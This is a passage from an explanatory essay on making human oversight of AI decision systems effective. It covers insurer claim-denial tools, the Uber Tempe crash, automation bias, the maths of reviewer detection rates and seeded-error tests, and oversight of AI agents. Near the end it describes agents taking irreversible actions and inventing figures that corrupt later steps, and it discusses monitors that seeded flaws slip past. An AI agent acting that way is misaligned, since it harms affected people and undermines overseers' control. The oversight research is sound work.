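UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict software decides anything, and describes it as a planning aid in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve further care but cannot refuse it. It says that only its roughly 122 physicians can refuse care, and that they do so without relying on the software.

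But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. A prediction can therefore affect when coverage ends even if no one uses it to refuse care, because a patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage sooner than one reviewed on day 20. UnitedHealth says the coordinator's clinical judgement ultimately determines the schedule, but a coordinator with a 1% target would have had little room to use that judgement.

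No court has decided who is right. Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued in March, left open whether the company uses nH Predict to decide on coverage. It required the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians involved. The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

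Figures quoted about the case don't settle the question either. The March order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth started using the contractor and its software at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. The "90% error rate" in the complaint is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, and very few patients challenged theirs.

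*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. People appealed only 18% of refusals, but insurers reversed 95% of those appealed, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in long-term care. naviHealth processed half of the requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed, according to EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight MA insurer denials for long-term care, rehab services*.

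These figures are weak evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth states that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. If that is true, people made these refusals without the software, and the reversal of nearly all those that were appealed reflects poorly on naviHealth's human reviewers.

An employer can look for this pressure in its own figures. Patients recover at different speeds, so actual stays should be scattered around the predicted length. If stays start to bunch close to that length after managers introduce a target, staff are probably following the prediction. A more accurate model would also bring stays closer to the prediction, so managers should check whether the bunching began with the target or with a software update. They should also find out what happened to the staff who departed from the predictions most often.

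The remedy is to take agreement with the model out of staff targets and judge people on whether their decisions hold up, for instance on appeal. A manager who wants to reverse an override should have to write down why.

Coordinators under threat of discipline may still have had causal power, because Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one. On that view, the threat would have affected the coordinators' intentions instead. Oversight designers therefore need to check both whether the override button works and what happens to people who press it.

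### Information and the time to use it

A reviewer needs to know only enough about a case to recognise and correct an error, but she can't do either without time to examine the case.

Cigna, another American insurer, used a system called PxDx to find claims where the diagnosis wasn't one the company accepted for the treatment. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctors signed refusals in batches, so they probably spent no time on most individual patients.

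Cigna replied that the system did simple matching for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim is refused after treatment can still have to pay the bill.

The lawsuit over PxDx is at a similar stage to the one against UnitedHealth. On 30 October 2026, members of Cigna plans asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They allege that Cigna unlawfully used an automated tool to refuse claims. The court has not yet decided whether it did.

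If the matching rule is simple and correct, refusing claims in bulk might produce few errors. But then the doctors' signatures add nothing, and a patient who believes a doctor looked at her claim is mistaken. An insurer could instead admit that the decisions are automated and offer a proper review to anyone who objects. Its doctors could spend those 100 hours on claims where something in the medical record might change the decision.

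Signs of rushed review are easy to find because most systems already record who signed what and when. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each refusal signs 3,000 an hour. Managers should compare the time reviewers spend on each case with the time it takes just to open a file, and check the fastest refusals as well as the average.

Disabling bulk approval for refusals would stop the worst of this. Sterz and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers slow down the system's output or call up more information on screen. The agency has to include the extra time in its staffing plan and let files wait on busy days so that reviewers keep that time.

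### Staying attentive

The design of a job can take away a person's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The oversight fails if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

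The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried about false alarms. The operator got an audible warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with Uber's own system.

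The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

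Uber had made the job harder a few months earlier, in autumn 2017, when it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It banned operators from using phones, but managers rarely watched the footage from the in-car camera, which could have shown whether operators obeyed. If managers had watched an hour of it every week, they might have noticed how often operators looked away. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the cars and installed a system that monitored operators' attention in real time.

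For a caseworker, the equivalent sign is a decline over the shift, such as shorter reviews and fewer overrides even though the files are no easier. The agency could then limit how long anyone reviews without a break and rotate people between reviewing, answering the phone and assessing claims from scratch. EU aviation security rules, for example, normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous work on X-ray images. The case for rotating caseworkers is weaker, because most of the evidence comes from tasks that involve watching for rare signals, which is more tedious than reading files. But rotation also helps caseworkers keep the skill they need to check the model's assessments, because they still assess some claims themselves.

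### Wanting to find the errors

A reviewer who has the authority and information to correct an error, and who is thinking clearly, may still have reasons not to. For instance, the professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

Sterz and colleagues describe how a reviewer's roles can conflict. For example, a recruiter may have to hire the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the model's ranking. If she can correct it only by inviting people whom the model rates as weaker, the two tasks conflict. The paper also mentions people who override a system's output to feel needed.

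Paperwork can also discourage reviewers from overriding a model. Suppose a caseworker has to write a report whenever she overrides the model but can approve its recommendation with one click. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who expects to have trouble explaining an override may not make it. Accountability can make people more careful, but requiring a report only for overrides may make them more careful about disagreeing with the model.

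Managers can test for this by comparing how often reviewers overrode the model before and after the form was introduced. If overrides fell while the model stayed the same, the form probably discouraged justified ones too. A simple remedy is to ask reviewers for one sentence of explanation whether they accept or override the model's recommendation. Where the budget allows, the person who checks for unfairness should not also have hiring targets.

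Reviewers also need to know that an override won't count against them if the information in the file justified it. Suppose the caseworker sees an unusual payment, takes it for back wages and approves the claim, but the payment later turns out to have come from a second job. If the payslip supported her reading, she did her work properly. An agency that punishes her will get fewer mistaken overrides, but probably fewer correct ones too. This policy wouldn't protect a reviewer who overrides at random, because she would have no reason to record. The argument for the policy rests mainly on how people respond to incentives elsewhere, rather than on direct evidence that it catches more errors.

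### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

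One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone off, but that only meant the system had sent the signal to close it.

The Tempe crash is a less clear example. The operator could have put down her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But Uber had removed her colleague, switched off the car's own emergency braking and neglected the camera footage. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same harm, so someone can deserve part of the blame and still be blamed for what others did.

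People who lack control seem to notice it. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. Outsiders may still blame them, since the professional using the AI got the most blame in the King's survey. A reviewer who feels that nothing depends on her may also put in less effort, although this experiment doesn't show that.

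Gaube and colleagues propose that organisations document their oversight, including each person's explicit tasks, before anything goes wrong. Such a document should cover managers as well as reviewers, to prevent a moral crumple zone. For the housing-benefit model, it could state that the caseworker checks the income calculation, that a named manager is responsible for giving her eight minutes to do it, and that the provider must tell the agency about known faults. It should also give the caseworker the right to hold a file she can't check properly, because otherwise she can only sign it or break the rules.

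After an error, the agency needs records that show whether these conditions held on the day:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer's screen showed and which documents she could open | Could she have found the error? |
| The size of her queue and the time allowed per file | Did she have time to look? |
| Overrides that managers reversed, with their reasons | Would her decision have stood? |
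| Reviewers' warnings about the system and the replies | Did managers already know about the problem? |
| Who set the targets and staffing levels, and when | Who else was responsible? |

Most systems record only what the reviewer clicked, so the log is evidence against her and no one else. After the crash in Tempe, the camera footage became important evidence about the operator's behaviour, but it could have helped prevent the crash if someone had watched it earlier. The UnitedHealth families had to go to court to get records of how the company evaluated and disciplined its staff.

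More detailed logs also let managers watch caseworkers minute by minute, which could bring back the pressure that the logs are meant to reveal. One way to limit this is to analyse the logs by team and open an individual's record only to investigate an error or a complaint.

### What helps people disagree with a machine

Some remedies try to change how a reviewer thinks about a case. The best known is to have her judge it before she sees the model's answer. Given what Agudo and colleagues found, the agency would also have to save that first judgement and send cases where she and the model disagree to someone else. The reviewer has to assess the whole claim herself, so the model no longer saves her work. This approach therefore makes most sense for a sample of files, or for types of claim that the model often gets wrong.

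Software can also make reviewers pause before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or decide before it appeared. The task was to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, but they still followed many of them. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People also liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that lets staff choose their own design would probably end up with the one that helps least.

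Explanations of an AI's recommendations are popular, but they don't reliably improve reviewers' decisions. They are meant to help a caseworker, for example, spot a bad reason for recommending refusal. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

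One reason may be that many explanations make an answer sound plausible without giving anyone a way to check it. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the recommendation. For instance, if the screen shows that the model counted a March payment as monthly wages, the caseworker can open the March payslip and see that this was wrong. Designers should therefore test whether an explanation helps people find errors, rather than rely on reviewers saying it is useful.

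Showing reviewers how confident the system is has had inconsistent results, according to Sterz and colleagues. They describe a more promising method, in which the system produces a short list of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the list has only one answer, the system uses it without review. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people restricted to the list chose more accurately than people who could give any answer. But a reviewer restricted to the list can't correct the system when the right answer isn't on it. The guarantee also holds only on average, so for a small group, such as people with irregular pay, the list could miss the right answer far more than 5% of the time.

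A second reader helps only if she is likely to catch errors that the first misses. Two readers who each catch 60% of errors independently will together catch 84%, but they will still catch only 60% if the same wrong recommendation misleads both in the same way. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews in a flight simulator and found that the crews were no better at avoiding errors caused by the automation. The second reader should therefore record her own verdict before seeing the first reader's and, ideally, before seeing the model's.

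In the same experiment, people whose training dealt explicitly with automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the system, but were no better at noticing problems the system hadn't flagged. Sterz and colleagues also suggest exposing people to the system's errors during training, so that they recognise them in real work. A warning about bias might help a caseworker question the model's income figure, but to notice a missing child supplement, she probably needs a reason to check what else the applicant is entitled to, such as a short list of common omissions.

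### What overseers ask for

Most of these remedies treat the reviewer as a source of error. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked what would make reviewing worth doing. They ran workshops with four groups of three people who had backgrounds in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

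Many of them tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades, or used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it shouldn't have given. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

Reviewers' preferences about what to check don't necessarily lead them to the errors that matter most. A reviewer who looks for undeserved points will miss students who should have received more, and the tests reviewers enjoy may be the ones the AI already marks well. An agency can assign some files by risk or at random and let caseworkers choose the rest.

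Faas and colleagues found that the participants wanted four things:

- a clear idea of their role and responsibilities
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its results
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- contact with other overseers and with the AI.

The first two fit the conditions of Sterz and colleagues well. Employers can more easily overlook the others, because a reviewer can process files without them. But contact with colleagues is useful in practice. A caseworker who mentions an odd back-pay case at a weekly meeting may learn that three colleagues have seen one too.

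Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a theory of good work design, which holds that jobs should be stimulating, let people master their tasks, give them some autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. The researchers did not measure whether the participants' designs would catch more errors, and a dozen people marking tests for 20 minutes can't show what it is like to review benefit claims for a year. The suggestions are most useful as a list of things to try. An agency can easily tell caseworkers what became of their overrides or give them an hour a week to compare difficult cases. It is even easier to ask caseworkers which part of the review seems pointless, and useful because they may well know before their managers do.

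## Testing whether the oversight works

Even if the benefits agency has given its caseworkers the documents, time and authority to disagree with the model, its managers still don't know whether the review prevents wrong refusals. They would have to find out to meet Ben Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, but most of the records they already keep won't help.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS says oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Signatures and training records are not evidence of such an impact, because they show only that someone was there to sign and had attended a course.

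The override rate reflects what reviewers did, but a low rate can mean either that the system is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Imagine two agencies whose models each recommend 300 refusals a day, and whose reviewers each override 12 of them. At the first agency, 15 of the refusals are wrong. The reviewers override 9 of these and 3 correct refusals, which leaves 9 wrong decisions. At the second, 45 are wrong, and the reviewers override 4 of these and 8 correct refusals, which leaves 49 wrong decisions. Both agencies would report an override rate of 4%, although review removes two fifths of the errors at the first and adds errors at the second.

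A target for overrides would not help, since reviewers could meet it by overriding at random. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO advised in 2019 flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

### When review reduces errors

To work out whether review helps, managers need three figures:

- p, the system's error rate: the share of its outputs that are wrong
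- h, the detection rate: the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers override
- f, the false override rate: the share of the right outputs that reviewers override.

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is p. Reviewers correct a share p·h of all cases and spoil a share (1 − p)·f, so the share of wrong decisions after review is p − p·h + (1 − p)·f. Review therefore reduces errors only if

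p·h > (1 − p)·f

This assumes that overriding a wrong output produces a right decision, which is true when the only options are to grant or refuse. If the caseworker also sets an amount, she may replace one wrong figure with another, and the agency should count that as an error she failed to correct.

The benefits agency's model recommends 300 refusals a day. The table shows what happens to them in review under different assumptions. It includes fractions because the figures are long-run averages.

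| Wrong refusals before review | h | f | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (p = 15%) | 60% | 10% | 27 | 25.5 | 43.5 |
| 45 (p = 15%) | 60% | 4% | 27 | 10.2 | 28.2 |
| 15 (p = 5%) | 60% | 4% | 9 | 11.4 | 17.4 |

In the top row, the reviewers catch most of the model's errors, but they introduce nearly as many as they correct, so the total number of errors barely falls. Reading 300 files for 8 minutes each takes 40 hours, so the agency spends about 27 hours for each wrong decision it avoids overall. With a false override rate of 4%, it spends less than two and a half hours.

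The bottom row shows the same reviewers after the provider has improved the model. They are as careful as before, but they now make the results worse because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to wrongly override. Dividing both sides of the condition by p·f gives h/f > (1 − p)/p. The detection rate therefore has to be more than 5.7 times the false override rate at p = 15%, 19 times at p = 5% and 99 times at p = 1%. With p at 5% and f above about 5.3%, even reviewers who caught every error would do more harm than good.

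So review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the system improves. The agency can partly avoid this problem by choosing which files people read. Suppose 12 of the 15 remaining errors are in 100 refusals that involve irregular pay or other features the model handles badly. If the reviewers read only those 100, with the same detection and false override rates, they correct 7.2 decisions and wrongly overturn 3.5, cutting the day's errors from 15 to 11.3. Reading all 300 would have raised them to 17.4.

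### When one mistake is worse than another

These sums treat a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does harm R and a wrongful payment does harm P, then review reduces harm when

p·h·R > (1 − p)·f·P

If the agency considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the detection rate at p = 5% needs to be only 3.8 times the false override rate. The reviewers in the bottom row of the table would then be worth having, because they prevent 9 wrongful refusals, which count as much as 45 wrongful payments, and cause only 11.4.

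An agency should decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before it sees the results, and explain its choice. If it decided afterwards, it could justify using almost any reviewers. Applicants can help to set the weights. Counting all mistakes equally is also a choice, and it is hard to defend for housing benefit.

If caseworkers also review approvals, a false override hurts the applicant by taking away money they are entitled to. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that Article 14 mentions only the tendency to rely on AI too much. A provider might therefore design its system so that reviewers override too often, leaving the deployer and the people affected to deal with the consequences.

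### Seeing errors and being willing to report them

Reviewers can lower their false override rate by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or by demanding more evidence before they override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate the two. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors, and response bias is how inclined they are to report one, given the evidence they think they see.

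*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the usual formulas, which in the terms used here are d′ = Z(h) − Z(f) for sensitivity and c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)] for response bias. Z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 10% becomes −1.28 and 4% becomes −1.75. A reviewer who overrides at random has a d′ of zero, because she overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. A higher c means she needs more evidence before she overrides.

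With h at 60% and f at 10%, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and c is 0.51. The next table shows what happens to the 300 refusals, 45 of them wrong, when reviewers change d′, c or both. The last column gives each wrongful refusal a weight of five and each wrongful payment a weight of one.

| Reviewers | h | f | d′ | c | Wrong decisions | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 45 | 225 |
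| As at present | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 43.5 | 116 |
| Slower to override | 41.5% | 4% | 1.53 | 0.98 | 36.5 | 142 |
| Quicker to override | 75% | 19.5% | 1.53 | 0.09 | 61 | 106 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.75 | 28.2 | 100 |

A manager who tells caseworkers to override only when they are sure can cut the number of wrong decisions from 43.5 to 36.5, which is close to the lowest they can reach with their present sensitivity. But the caseworkers miss more wrongful refusals, so the weighted harm rises. Telling them to override whenever they have doubts has the opposite effects. Reducing both wrong decisions and weighted harm requires better sensitivity, which an instruction can't provide. Caseworkers need something that helps them tell wrong recommendations from right ones, such as the payslips, time to read them or practice with irregular pay.

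The best threshold for overriding depends on how common errors are, how sensitive the reviewers are and what each kind of mistake costs, according to the model in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It therefore changes when the system does. Calculations in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) suggest that people should lean towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and that the same habit can hurt when they are the more accurate ones. (That paper reverses the sign of c, so that a positive value means a tendency to reject the AI's advice.)

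An overall accuracy score can hide a change in people's threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they say yes. Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, while those who had only the tools kept about the same threshold as people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their thresholds were no more stable.

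Each participant judged only 20 sets of words, and a word puzzle is very different from a benefits file. Still, the agency could introduce a new screen, find that the number of wrong decisions hadn't changed and miss that wrongful refusals had replaced wrongful payments.

The formulas assume that the evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, which may not be true of real files. Managers should use d′ and c to work out what kind of help their reviewers need, and h and f to judge the review itself.

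### Comparing the system, the person and both

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests that a proper test could have overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect its errors and override them accurately. The paper warns that this takes money and people trained in empirical research. A benefits agency can do a cheaper version with its own closed cases.

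An agency testing its oversight needs a set of files for which it knows the right answer. Two experienced caseworkers can each assess every file using all its documents, without seeing the model's recommendation, and a third can settle their disagreements. The set should include approvals as well as refusals. Without the model, caseworkers would have to decide every application and might wrongly turn down some of the approvals. A test that used only refusals would miss those mistakes.

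The agency then runs the model on the files and has a different group of caseworkers decide them. These caseworkers see the model's recommendation for a random half of the files. They should get as much time per file as in normal work. The results give the error rates of the model alone, the caseworkers alone and the two together.

The review is helping if caseworkers and the model together make fewer mistakes than the model alone, and the model is helping if they make fewer than caseworkers alone. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when people and AI together do better than either alone, and treat this as the most demanding form of effective oversight. The agency can justify using both without synergy, because a combination slightly less accurate than the model alone may still do less harm once the agency weights mistakes by how serious they are.

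A less demanding form in the same framework is handover, where people take over when the system fails. The agency can test this by switching off the model for a morning and checking whether staff can process the urgent claims by hand and how accurately they do it.

### How many seeded errors

Measuring the detection rate on real errors requires checking many files. If 15% of refusals are wrong, the agency would have to establish the right answer for about 620 refusals to find 93 wrong ones. If 5% are wrong, it would need 1,860. The agency can avoid most of this effort by using seeded errors, which are outputs it knows are wrong and puts into the reviewers' work.

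The number 93 comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion. To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, the agency needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92.2

which rounds up to 93 seeded errors. Estimating it to within 5 points would take 369. These figures are for the office as a whole. If eight reviewers each receive about 12 of the 93, a reviewer who catches 60% of hers has a margin of error of nearly 28 points, far too wide for judging her individually.

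The agency also needs files that it knows the model got right, because seeded errors can't be used to measure the false override rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a useful design, although it tested AI reviewers of scientific papers rather than human reviewers. It used one clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms, and three copies with planted errors that ranged from subtle to blatant. The benefits agency would need about 369 refusals known to be right to estimate a false override rate of about 4% to within 2 percentage points. Reviewing these and the 93 wrong refusals would take about 62 hours, or a day and a half of the whole team's reading time.

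Even a test of this size can't show whether reviewers help if they correct about as many errors as they introduce. If the true detection rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the reviewers correct between 22.5 and 31.5 of the 45 wrong refusals. With a false override rate of 10%, they also introduce 25.5 errors, so the agency couldn't tell whether they help. It could be confident that they do if the rate were 4%, because they would then introduce only 10.2.

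Seeded errors should resemble the model's real ones. An income figure with an extra zero is easier to spot than back wages that look like regular pay. The agency can copy error patterns from successful appeals and have other caseworkers check the seeded errors before using them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tested whether AI models could spot flaws in experimental designs, human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. If experienced caseworkers can't agree that a seeded error is wrong, missing it should not count against anyone.

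If a filter decides which refusals caseworkers see, the agency should add the seeded errors before the filter runs, because a wrong refusal that no caseworker opens harms the applicant as much as one that a caseworker misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that AI companies measure the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

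### Results for each group

An overall detection rate can hide how badly a check works for the people who need it most. Suppose 30 of the 45 wrong refusals concern people with regular wages and 15 concern people with irregular pay. If reviewers catch 24 of the 30 and 3 of the 15, their detection rate is 60% overall, but 80% for people with regular wages and 20% for people with irregular pay. To measure each group's rate as precisely as the overall rate, the agency needs roughly 93 seeded errors per group. It can start with the groups it has reason to worry about, based on appeals or its knowledge of the model.

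Managers also have to decide what counts as fair. If reviewers catch the same share of mistakes for every group, a group about which the model makes more mistakes will still have more wrong refusals. Aiming for an equal share of wrong decisions after review might mean reviewing one group's files more closely. Langer and colleagues say that testing whether people can detect unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Testing can't settle which standard to use, and some standards conflict.

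### Repeating the test, and deciding what counts as failure

A test result applies only to the version of the model, the screen and the group of reviewers that the agency tested. The agency should repeat the test after the provider updates the model, after the benefit rules or the screen change, and after many caseworkers leave. It should also test at fixed intervals, because people can change even when nothing else does. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants in two of the three groups that received recommendations lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Researchers haven't settled how often to retest. Once a year, with a smaller test after each update, seems a sensible start for a benefits agency.

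Managers should write down what they will do about a bad result before they see it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that, in hindsight, an organisation can defend any arrangement as the best possible one. The benefits agency might set these rules:

- If review doesn't reduce weighted harm, the agency redesigns it and tests again within two months.
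- If the detection rate for any tested group is below 50%, a second caseworker reads that group's refusals until it improves.
- If the redesigned review also fails, the model stops recommending refusals.

The 50% threshold is only an example. The rules should also state whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the bottom of its margin of error, which is stricter. A measured rate of 60% from 93 seeds only just passes the stricter test.

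### Seeding errors without harming anyone

Other industries already test their oversight with planted cases. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples or face sanctions. The assessors know the test samples' results, but the laboratories don't. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test like this for the people who review AI activity inside the leading AI companies.

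AESIA's rule of keeping deliberate errors in a test environment is the safest option, but reviewers who suspect a test may catch more errors than usual, as Pistillo and colleagues also note. Putting the deliberate errors among live files reduces this problem but creates others.

The agency should never attach a wrong recommendation to a real applicant's claim. It can invent applicants, or build them from closed cases with the identifying details changed, just as the X-ray tests show screeners a weapon that isn't in any passenger's bag. The software should prevent a test file from triggering a letter or a payment, even if the caseworker approves it. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of test files and check every evening that none has left the office. If a caseworker phones the "applicant", a member of the test team should answer.

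Test files can still harm real applicants in less obvious ways. Reading five a day takes 40 minutes, which leaves 8 seconds less for each of the 300 real refusals. A caseworker may also assume that a very strange real file is a test and not help the applicant. The agency should tell staff to treat every file as real, and make the test files no stranger than the ordinary ones.

Too many seeds would also distort the measurement, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. Adding five seeds a day to 45 real errors changes little. If the model made only three errors a day, five seeds would more than double the share of wrong files, so the agency would do better to add one a day and wait longer for its result.

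To treat caseworkers fairly, managers should tell them that test files exist, but not which ones, and consult their representatives about the arrangements before starting. The software can reveal a test file as soon as the caseworker has decided it, which gives her feedback that the job usually lacks. Managers should not discipline anyone over results from a dozen test files. If caseworkers think the test is a trap, they will probably override the AI more often to be safe, which would change the behaviour the agency wants to measure.

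The agency can check whether the seeds are realistic by having experienced caseworkers reassess a random sample of real refusals after review. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeds but only 35% of the model's real errors, the seeds are too easy to spot and the agency should rely on the lower figure.

### What to publish

The agency could publish a statement such as "In March, our caseworkers overrode 56 of 93 refusals that we knew to be wrong (60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points) and 15 of 369 that we knew to be right (4%, with a margin of about 2 points)." Saying only that "a trained member of staff reviews every decision" gives an applicant almost no information. Outsiders also need the model's own error rate to work out whether review reduces errors or adds them.

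The rest of what they need would fit on a page:

- the number of wrong decisions with and without review, and how the agency established the right answers
- the results for each group large enough to report without identifying anyone
- how the agency made the seeded errors, and whether it put them among live files
- the time reviewers had for each file in the test and have in normal work
- the weight the agency gives to each kind of mistake
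- the date, the version of the model and any changes since
- the rules for failure, whether the review passed and what the agency did if it didn't.

The agency can keep the test files secret so that its reviewers don't learn to recognise them. It has less reason to hide a poor result. News that caseworkers miss 40% of the model's errors would be embarrassing, but caseworkers at an agency that has never measured its detection rate may be missing more.

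Publishing also creates a temptation to use easy seeds, so someone independent, such as a national audit office, should choose some of the test files and see the full results. Pistillo and colleagues recommend independent checks of what AI companies report, but show that these can fall short. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment to date, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and one planned check disappeared partway through. An auditor of the benefits agency should report any files the agency withheld and any part of the test it stopped.

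## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to follow hundreds of actions, some of which take effect immediately. By contrast, a caseworker who reviews a recommendation to refuse an application makes one judgment, before anything happens to the applicant.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that agents usually plan and decide for themselves to some degree, over several steps, to reach a goal that a user has set.

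Suppose the benefits agency also finds emergency housing for families who have lost their homes. A housing officer asks an agent to book a hotel for a family of four. The agent might take 40 actions in three minutes as it reads the file, searches hotel websites, compares prices and distances from the children's school, fills in a form, pays and emails the confirmation.

### Why checking one output at a time breaks down

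Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of the 40 actions is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, about a third of bookings will contain at least one mistake. The agent may correct some of these, and others will do no harm. But a mistake can spread. IMDA gives the example of an agent inventing an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little. If the hotel agent misreads the size of the family at the start, its later actions may all look correct even though they are based on the wrong number of people.

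The agent also works faster than the officer can read, so she might still be looking at its first search when it pays. She could keep control by approving every action, but IMDA warns that constant approval requests lead to alert fatigue and automation bias.

Some actions are irreversible. The agency might get its money back from the hotel, but it can't take back an email that gave the family's new address to the wrong person. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, the service other companies use to build on its models, were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would take about one irreversible action for every three 40-action tasks.

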